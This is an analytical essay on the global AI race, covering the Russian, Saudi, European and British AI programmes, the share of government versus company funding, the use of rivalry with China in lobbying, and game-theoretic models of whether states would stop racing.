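Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, estimated in 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones. He blamed a lack of computing power, said the winners are now those who can run many experiments at once, and expected the lag to persist, according to Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей* (2026). With China four to eight months behind the United States, that would put Russia 10 to 14 months behind the United States. This probably understates the gap, as GigaChat, which Gref's bank makes,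 failed some fairly basic problems in Novaya Gazeta's tests.

Russian companies have tried several ways to get chips, with little success. Imports of AI-related chips in 2024 were 84% lower than before the 2022 invasion, although that figure leaves out some shipments through third countries. Smugglers brought in thousands of servers in 2024 but only dozens in 2026. Russia's leading supercomputers, which Yandex and Sber built before the heaviest sanctions, still run on old Nvidia chips. The first Russian-designed AI chips from the company Baikal should arrive around 2029 or 2030. In May 2026 Gref said he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) notes that he has to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

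Demand for AI is growing quickly in Russia. Russian companies' use of cloud graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, was six times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. But much of the demand is for foreign models. On Yandex's own platform for business customers, Yandex models processed only 54% of the text in that period. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek together processed about 35%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Russian buyers were already getting about 90% of their computing infrastructure from foreign vendors in 2014, according to estimates collected in The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, so the main change since then has been in which foreign suppliers they use.

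Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, thinks weak property rights and courts are a more fundamental problem for Russia than sanctions. He argues that technology stagnates in countries where a small circle holds all the power. This plausibly helps explain why Russian founders leave, but as a general rule it is hard to reconcile with China, where a small circle also holds the power and developers are months behind the frontier.

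None of this prevents Russia from using AI in war, because a small computer running well-known methods can be enough. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian investigators believe that no human picked its final target. Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026) says the drone used a commercial Nvidia minicomputer that Russia isn't supposed to be able to buy.

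### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi government's main worry is its dependence on oil, which still brings in more than half of its revenue. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman wants other industries in place before demand for oil falls, and he has chosen AI as one of them. In May 2025 he launched Humain, an AI company owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The neighbouring United Arab Emirates had started on AI earlier, which made the Saudi effort more urgent.

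Humain plans to have 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and roughly 6 gigawatts by 2034. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants it to become the world's third-largest AI provider, after the United States and China. Within days of its launch, it announced agreements with Nvidia and AMD, the two leading American designers of AI chips, each for up to 500 megawatts of computing over five years. That November it added plans for a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI. These are all intentions, and they probably overlap, so adding the figures together would overstate the planned capacity.

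In 2024, Saudi Arabia's data centres, including those not used for AI, had a total capacity of only about 300 megawatts. Humain began building in Riyadh and Dammam in 2025 and planned to open both sites in early 2026, with up to 100 megawatts each. Even if both reached full capacity on schedule, Humain would have about a tenth of what it wants by 2030.

Humain's expansion depends more on American permission than on Saudi money. It needs a US export licence to import advanced Nvidia chips, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest, on condition that Humain met security and reporting requirements. At about two kilowatts each, including cooling, those chips would draw about 70 megawatts, less than a twentieth of Humain's 2030 target. To reach that target, Humain will need further US approvals for years.

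The PIF has also had to cut spending. It has scaled back Neom, the enormous development in the north-western desert, and in early 2026 planners were reportedly considering using part of the site for data centres. At that point AI was benefiting from the cuts. In February 2026 Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, shortly before Musk merged it with his rocket company, SpaceX. Humain has its own model, ALLaM, which specialises in Arabic, but nobody considers it a rival to the best American models. With about 35 million people, the kingdom has too few customers for the data centres it plans, so Humain has to attract foreign companies.

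### The European Union and Britain

European leaders worry about slow growth and about relying on American technology. A 2024 report for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, found that American developers had built around 70% of foundation models since 2017 and that three American companies held more than 65% of the European cloud market.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. A group of companies and investors had separately pledged about €150 billion of this, and the Commission promised to find the other €50 billion. It set aside €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites. The formal competition was due to open by the end of that year but slipped into 2026,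 so a gigafactory is unlikely to be working before 2027.

Europe's public supercomputers are smaller. JUPITER, which opened in Jülich, Germany, in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. By October 2025 the EU had also chosen 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers.

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, is the EU's best-known developer of general-purpose models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Alphabet spends that much in about four days. Mistral trained Large 3, released that December, on 3,000 Nvidia chips. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to install 13,800 more near Paris. Its models sell well to European companies and governments that want to keep their data out of American control, and they don't have to be the best in the world to do so.

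The EU has also delayed some of its AI regulation. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to wait until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. Fear of falling behind clearly contributed to the delay. But the postponed rules mostly concern how companies use AI. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models had already started in August 2025, so the delay does little to help anyone training a frontier model.

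Britain is outside the EU and its AI Act. It has DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, but its public computing is modest. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the country's most powerful supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government has promised to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. In September 2025, American companies pledged to invest £31 billion in British technology, mostly in data centres. Seven months later, OpenAI paused its part, a project called Stargate UK, citing energy prices and regulation.

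### Announcements and delivery

| | Announced | In place, with the latest firm date |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 11 trillion roubles of extra GDP by 2030; nuclear plants for AI | 1.2–1.7 GW of data centres of all kinds (July 2026), about 11% of it hit in October; GigaChat 4 (November 2026) |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.9 GW by 2030, about 6 GW by 2034 | Roughly 300 MW of data centres of all kinds (2024); licence for up to 35,000 chips (November 2025) |
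| European Union | €200 billion; up to five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each | JUPITER, with about 24,000 chips (September 2025); 19 AI factories chosen (October 2025) |
| Britain | £31 billion from American companies; 20 times the public computing by 2030 | Isambard-AI, with 5,448 chips (July 2025); Stargate UK on hold (April 2026) |

It is hard to say what share of any promise governments have kept, because they tend to announce money or gigawatts and then receive chips. A data centre can also take two years to build, and much of what Riyadh and Brussels announced in 2025 was not due by 2026, so an unfinished gigafactory is weak evidence of failure. Stargate UK is stronger evidence, because OpenAI stopped the project for reasons that apply to others in Britain.

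### Three ways to contribute

A country can advance the frontier by training a model that does something no earlier model could, or by inventing a method that the leading developers adopt. It can also supply those developers with money, electricity, equipment or customers. Or it can catch up by using methods that others have already worked out. Catching up can substantially change a country's economy or army, but it usually doesn't improve the world's best model. DeepSeek is one exception, because it began as a follower but other developers soon adopted the training methods it published.

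Russia is catching up, with a lot of help. It contributes little to AI progress, even as a customer, because sanctions bar Nvidia from selling to it and Yandex can run Qwen's openly published weights without paying Alibaba for each use. Its larger contribution has been people who left. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, was born in the Soviet Union. Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, now runs Nebius, a Netherlands-based company that signed a multibillion-dollar deal in 2025 to supply Microsoft with AI computing.

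Saudi Arabia is a supplier to American AI developers. Humain's $3 billion helped xAI pay for training, and a data centre in Saudi Arabia could later give xAI room to expand. The money is useful to xAI, but it is less than half a percent of what the four big American companies are spending in 2026.

EU companies build models, chipmaking machines and data centres. Mistral publishes good work but is mostly catching up. ASML makes machines that every producer of advanced chips needs. Nebius is based in Amsterdam but planned to supply Microsoft from a data centre in New Jersey, which shows how hard it is to assign companies to continents. I suspect Europe's largest contribution to the frontier is the money its companies pay American cloud providers.

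Britain does advance the frontier, through DeepMind's researchers in London, but Alphabet owns the results and pays for most of the computing.

### Five racers or two?

Chips, money and test results suggest that two camps, rather than three, are competing to build the most capable models. The commentary in 凤凰网 also counts two, and says most people who follow technology couldn't name a Russian model. Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs the Russian parliament's committee on information policy, counts three countries in the AI race: China, the United States and Russia.

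The Russian, Saudi and European programmes support part of the argument that AI progress is inevitable, because they show that fear of falling behind is common and leads very different governments to invest at the same time. They give much less support to the premise that others could carry on if one country stopped, because they depend on the United States and China. Humain, Mistral, JUPITER and Isambard-AI all rely on American-designed chips, and most Russian developers start from Chinese models. A decision in Washington or Beijing could set back several of these programmes at once, so it would be a mistake to count each as an independent backup.

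Countries that don't lead the race still contribute slightly to AI progress, because every extra buyer enlarges the market for chips and gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories and design better products. If Nvidia's chips cost about $40,000 each, Humain's 35,000 would cost $1.4 billion, less than the four American companies spend in a day. The chips for all five European gigafactories would cost about $20 billion, which those companies spend in ten days. While chips are scarce, some of these sales would also just move chips from Texas to Riyadh or Jülich.

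The secondary powers could matter more as hosts. If the United States restricted the training of frontier models, a company might try to move its researchers to London, Paris or Riyadh, where the government would be friendly and, in Riyadh, very rich. Today's modest data centres would then matter much more, because installed chips keep working after exports stop. But a host would need new chips to sustain progress at close to its present pace, and Humain needs American licences for the ones it wants. A host would also have to protect its data centres from attack. Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and Ukrainian drones reached Russian ones in October.

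## Is it national rivalry that pays for AI progress?

National rivalry mostly does not pay for AI progress, at least at the frontier. Four American companies are spending roughly 260 times as much on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI, as the US government requested for AI research. Most of their reasons for spending would remain if China dropped out of the race. Rivalry mainly brings American companies permits, contracts, export licences and a strong argument against regulation.

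### State money and company money

The argument that the race makes AI progress inevitable assumes that fear of falling behind causes the investment. One test is to look at who pays. In the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), the White House puts its request for AI research and development at $2.8 billion for fiscal 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. Taking the middle of that range gives

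730 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 260.

The federal figure is a request for research money only, while the companies' budgets cover more than AI, so the two aren't exactly comparable. But even if a quarter of the companies' money had nothing to do with AI, the rest would still be almost 200 times the federal request.

The ratio could soon fall sharply. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them, according to FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal*. If Congress granted all of it and the companies spent no more than in 2026, the ratio would be about 23 to 1. Full funding is far from certain, because the Pentagon's overall budget relied on $350 billion that Congress had yet to approve, DefenseScoop reported. One AI programme, worth $4.2 billion, depended entirely on that money and had never received any before, according to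 Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

Meanwhile the White House wants to spend less on other science. It requested about $4 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2027, less than half of the $8.75 billion that Congress approved for 2026, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reported that the same budget would provide $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and cut non-defence research by 10%. The think tank CSIS argues in *Innovation Lightbulb* that private capital can't replace public money for basic science. If so, the ratio of 260 understates the state's contribution over the decades, but it is also harder to explain why a government that fears losing a technology race would propose these cuts.

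The balance between state and company money is very different elsewhere:

| | Government money | Company money | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $2.8 billion requested for AI research, fiscal 2026 | $720–740 billion, four companies, 2026 | Under 0.5% |
| China | About 90 billion yuan a year from three national funds | 932 billion yuan, 13 companies, 2026 | Under a tenth |
| European Union | €50 billion of InvestAI | €150 billion of InvestAI | A quarter |
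| Saudi Arabia | Humain, which the sovereign wealth fund owns | Mostly plans by foreign partners | Most of it so far |
| Russia | Sber, the leading developer, is a state-controlled bank | $1.5–2.5 billion for hardware, all companies | Impossible to separate |

The estimate for China assumes that the chip fund and the AI fund pay out over ten years and the venture fund over 20. It leaves out cheap loans and local subsidies, but it counts a good deal of money, some of it private, that will go to chips and other technologies. The numbers are rough, but governments seem to pay a larger share where companies are further from the frontier. Government money spent for fear of falling behind therefore seems to fund a lot of catching up and rather little of the work that produces the world's best models.

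### What would remain without the rivalry

If China announced that it was leaving AI to the United States, and the US government believed it, Google would still have to compete with OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies use fear of Chinese AGI to justify racing each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper about how the US government could reassure its rivals, concedes that companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation to develop powerful AI.

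Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly offered individual AI researchers as much as $1 billion to join the company, while the US federal bureau that is supposed to stop chips being smuggled to China gets about $50 million a year. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this comparison in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

Expected profit would also remain a reason to invest if the national rivalry ended. In 2017 Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars in public money, arguing that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that one official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI raised billions anyway, including $13 billion from Microsoft, which had good commercial reasons to invest.

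Scientific ambition would also drive AI progress without national rivalry, though nobody can put a figure on its effect. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, told Transformer that Americans treat achieving AGI as "a heroic narrative" in which one laboratory opens a new era for humanity. People who see their work that way don't need a foreign enemy to motivate them.

Some subsidies would probably continue even without rivalry between countries. Harvard Law School's *Move Fast Break Things* (2026), the announcement of a talk on the origins of the AI race, says that American states once competed for high-tech companies by offering tax breaks and deregulation, in the hope of becoming the next Silicon Valley. Texas would have a reason to compete with Virginia for a data centre whether or not the United States was competing with China.

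The timing also favours commercial explanations. American fears of a Chinese lead in AI date from 2017, but the four companies' spending has nearly tripled in the past two years. Investors may lend more freely because they expect Washington to rescue companies it considers strategically important, which would be a real contribution from rivalry that doesn't appear in any budget. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thinks the race makes these companies look too important to fail.

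### What rivalry adds

The clearest effects of rivalry are on what governments allow and encourage:

- Faster permits: the White House put its July 2025 promise of quicker approval for data centres in a plan called *Winning the Race*.
- Subsidies: the 2022 grants for chip factories followed a debate in which members of Congress often invoked competition with China.
- Military contracts: the data company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, in a period when its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, was pressing for more military AI spending to counter China.
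- Chip diplomacy: Humain's November 2025 licence for Nvidia chips fits an American policy of getting other countries to build on American technology.
- Resistance to regulation: in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law.

Some government measures may matter more than their cost suggests. If a company has the money for a data centre but can't get it connected to the grid, a quick permit helps it more than another subsidy. But rivalry also takes revenue away from AI companies. Export controls closed much of the Chinese market to American chip companies, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* (2025) notes that the controls left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". With more Chinese customers, Nvidia would have more money to develop its next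 chip.

### The race as a lobbying argument

The AI Now Institute tracked when competition with China came up as an argument in American policy debates, and found that opponents had used it against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. In the two years or so before mid-2025, companies and officials also began using it to seek support such as investment and subsidies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an early example, the notes Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing on Facebook's privacy failures, in which he warned that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese ones.

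Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, wrote that article. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win, and works mainly from speeches, hearings and the comments that companies sent the White House in March 2025. OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright on training data.

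Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating would last, regulation slows companies down, and getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three claims. His case against a lasting lead relies partly on the gap in model scores falling from 9% to 2%, which is weak evidence because such percentages mean little. His evidence that good rules can help innovation comes largely from environmental regulation, and it is not obvious that AI companies would respond like carmakers. Abiri also sees a similar sacrifice in Beijing, which dropped a plan for blanket licensing of generative AI in 2023, though he admits that the evidence about Chinese motives is more circumstantial.

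Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) compares American rhetoric about the race with what China says and does. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), which he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, studies technology companies and their leaders as power brokers. The Transformer article, by one of the co-authors, draws on the second paper to trace the story from 2017 through advertisements, testimony, lobbying and political appointments. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the same firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China get ahead. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says it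 is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

People use the rivalry with China to argue for opposing policies. Senators have heard that America can't regulate AI because China won't, but at one of the Senate hearings that Leach studied, the head of a company called DeepMedia AI warned them against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". People also cite the rivalry both for and against selling chips to China. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported on plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips there if the US government got 15% of the revenue. Amodei said the sales were "mortgaging our future as a country", while AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, saw an opportunity to spread American technology.

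This evidence shows that companies use the race to get what they want, but not how often they succeed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after a campaign against it, but that doesn't prove the campaign persuaded him. Industry also didn't invent the story of the race alone. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes it largely to state actors and policy pundits who see AI as a key to national security. Much of the history in Transformer's article is about officials, researchers and foundations who apparently believed what they were saying, and whose export controls cost Nvidia a lot of money. One of those foundations is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

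People who profit from a warning can still be right, so it makes sense to check each of their claims separately. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, thinks key parts of the AGI-race story need closer examination but accepts that competition with China is real, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call some rivalry inevitable for now. They deny, however, that China is racing to AGI. Some of the claims are poorly supported. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, whereas in 2026 American companies are spending five to seven times as much as Chinese ones. The claim that China has capable developers close behind the frontier is much better supported.

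### What would safety rules cost the American lead?

The claim that safety rules would make a country lose the race can also be roughly checked, and Alexander tried this for the main American proposals of 2025, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

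He starts from two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, which already run similar tests, and guesses that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work. He expects training GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1%. He adds another 1% for what campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. He credits America with ten times as much compute as China, so the advantage after regulation would be

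10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8.

Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years. If time gained rises with the logarithm of compute, losing 2% of compute shortens that lead by about 0.9% (log 1.02 ÷ log 10), or three to six days.

He also considers the case in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and ten such burdens accumulate. Training costs would then double, and the advantage would fall to fivefold. Decisions about chips could reduce the advantage further. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China.

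The weakest part of the estimate is the price of GPT-6, which is a guess. If training cost $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same tests would be ten times as large a share of it. Alexander also converts delay into money, but companies can't always make up lost time by spending more. Chinese models are about four to eight months behind, not one to two years, so a rule that delayed each new model by a month could use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead. Less of the lead would be lost if the company kept developing the next model while it waited. His figure also covers modest rules, not a pause. He says that even a mutual ban on building AI could favour China, which could keep improving its chips during the ban.

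Alexander sympathises with the people who want these rules, so his claims need as much scrutiny as OpenAI's. But his conclusion that current proposals would barely reduce the American lead is more reliable than his exact estimate, because it would hold even if the estimate were fairly far off. Some rules might even extend the lead. SB 53 makes companies describe how they protect their models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. He worries more about laws like Colorado's, which burdens the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI, because China hopes to win by putting AI to use.

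### How belief in a race can start one

If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing, they could cause it to race. Officials who believe this restrict chip sales to China. Chinese officials then put more money into making their own chips and look for ways to retaliate, which the Americans take as proof that they were right. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" of this kind and warns that a cornered China could look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait. The pattern resembles what political scientists call a security dilemma, except that it can begin with a misreading of what the other side wants.

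Talk of a race can also weaken advocates of caution in the rival country. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its 2025 action plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it is easy to believe because American advocates of regulation have the same trouble whenever Beijing announces a plan.

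*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, makes a related argument. According to the summary in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

There is good evidence of such a spiral in chips, but little in superintelligence. In April 2025, two and a half years after Washington imposed sweeping export controls, Xi told the Politburo that China had to master high-end chips and basic software. The controls probably added urgency to an older ambition, since the State Council was already complaining about China's weakness in chips in 2017. But China's current five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which doesn't suggest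 that American rhetoric has frightened the government into a sprint. China has its own debate about whether it can prioritize safety while competing with America, and Alexander thinks visible American caution might help the Chinese who say it can.

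## Why might states keep racing when they see the dangers?

A government may keep racing despite knowing the dangers because it thinks stopping alone would be worse. Whether it is right depends on how likely its rivals are to stop too, how much the winner would gain, and how bad it would be to lose control of the technology. In several game-theoretic models, two sufficiently frightened countries would rather both stop than both race, but each will stop only if it trusts the other to do the same. In one of these models, however, a country with a comfortable lead stops even while its rival keeps going. Whether a government will stop alone therefore depends on what it believes about its situation.

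Some American officials do hold such beliefs. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who concedes that military AI may not reliably do what people intend but thinks moving too slowly is riskier.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) show in *The Manhattan Trap* how racing can make sense even when human survival is at stake. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. It believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers all these outcomes equally bad, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back if it thought China was less than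 10% likely to go ahead. Its decision therefore depends as much on what it expects China to do as on how dangerous the technology is.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less secure. This can happen even if neither wants war or conquest. It is most likely when states can't tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report for the think tank RAND. The two are especially hard to tell apart in AI, because the same general-purpose model can help to defend a computer network or attack one.

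AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile stockpiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI are imprecise, so two governments could reach different conclusions about which is stronger. Both may expect to win a war if they think they are ahead, and both have a reason to speed up if they think they are about to fall behind. A government that fears a surprise attack may also give machines more control over its weapons, to save time in a crisis. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, which was designed to help launch a nuclear counterattack if the leadership was destroyed.

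The security dilemma explains how states that want only to be safe can start racing. Whether they could stop depends on what each would do if the other stopped first.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

People who say the race can't stop usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. *Against racing to AGI* represents their view with these payoffs, where country A's comes first:

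| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. Each gets 2, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it even if it were sure the other would keep it.

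Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is a trust game instead. Each country prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but races if it expects the other to race. With A's payoff again first, their numbers are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too, but if B races, A still does slightly better by racing. The game has two Nash equilibria, combinations of choices that neither player can improve on by changing only its own choice. Both countries hold back in one and race in the other. They can get stuck racing even though each would much prefer that both held back.

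In a trust game, countries don't need to be certain of each other to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, then holding back is worth 10*q* to A, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think inspections that are far from perfect could be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspections would fail unless they led to punishment for cheating.

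The argument that the race is a trust game starts from racing advocates' belief that superintelligence could overpower any army. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack before anyone finished building it. An AI that escaped control would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to that country's enemies. A company, project leader or part of the security services that controlled the superintelligence could also overpower the rest of the country. Winning would therefore be much less attractive than it sounds.

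This is a good argument that two racing countries would both be worse off, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. For the race to be a trust game, a country must also prefer to hold back when its rival has *already* stopped. That is harder to show, because a country without a competitor could take its time and build more safely. *Against racing to AGI*, for example, describes the dangers of a race and then lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. But each country still gets 4 by racing alone and only 3 if both hold back, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

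### How much danger would change the game?

Abraham and colleagues work out when one game becomes the other. In their model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and exactly one of them gets to AGI first. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still has a chance *x* of coming first, but *x* is less than half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the risk of accidents, misuse or war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

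(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival is careful. If *c* is larger than that, the game is a trust game. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country beats an accelerating one a quarter of the time. A country then gains 0.25 × 8 = 2 by accelerating while its rival is careful. If *c* is 1, both countries accelerate, but if *c* is 3, each is willing to be careful as long as the other is.

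In this model, no country stays careful while its rival accelerates, however great the harm. Both suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates, so the other adds no danger by joining in, and it improves its chance of coming first. This result is the models' strongest support for the claim that no state will stop alone. It assumes that two reckless countries are no more dangerous than one, which the RAND team says future work might change.

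*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar assumption to argue that fear won't stop a race to AGI in the way it has prevented nuclear war. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't attack survives, and the more damage retaliation would do, the larger the prize needed to justify a first strike. If *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy and *D* is the damage from retaliation, the prize has to be worth at least (1 − *π*)*D*/*π*, before counting other losses. With a 10% chance of success, that is nine times the damage. In a race to AGI, a country that waits doesn't make catastrophe any less likely, because its rival may cause one anyway. But this is only true if the rival carries on, since if both wait, neither builds the system that could cause the catastrophe.

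*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, considers what a country would do if its rival agreed not to build superintelligence at all. It could also refrain, in which case nothing happens, or it could build alone and take its chances. If a catastrophe would be *k* times as bad as winning would be good, refraining is better once the risk of catastrophe exceeds

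1 / (1 + *k*).

If a country's rival has stopped racing, and a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, the country does better to stop too only if the risk of catastrophe is above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad, and to 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how terrible losing would be, because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. One reader objected that the people making the decision may have private reasons to gamble. A leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing might accept a risk that would be senseless for the country.

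Governments also choose repeatedly whether to race. In an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later. AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues find that mutual caution can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if, until it does, both sides are better off being cautious than accelerating. The second condition might well hold for two countries that both spent less on AI. But as AGI gets closer, countries would need an agreement more and find it harder to sustain, because the prize for coming first matters more and the threat of later retaliation matters less.

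In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. In the simplest version of Root's model, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the competition worse. The two countries have a reason to cooperate only when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both. The two RAND papers differ on whether repetition encourages cooperation, but both find that a large shared danger does.

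### More competitors, less caution

In these models, countries either care about safety or don't. In practice, developers can also cut corners a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) was among the first papers to model this.

In one model of an AI race, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

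Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The extra risk only matters if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

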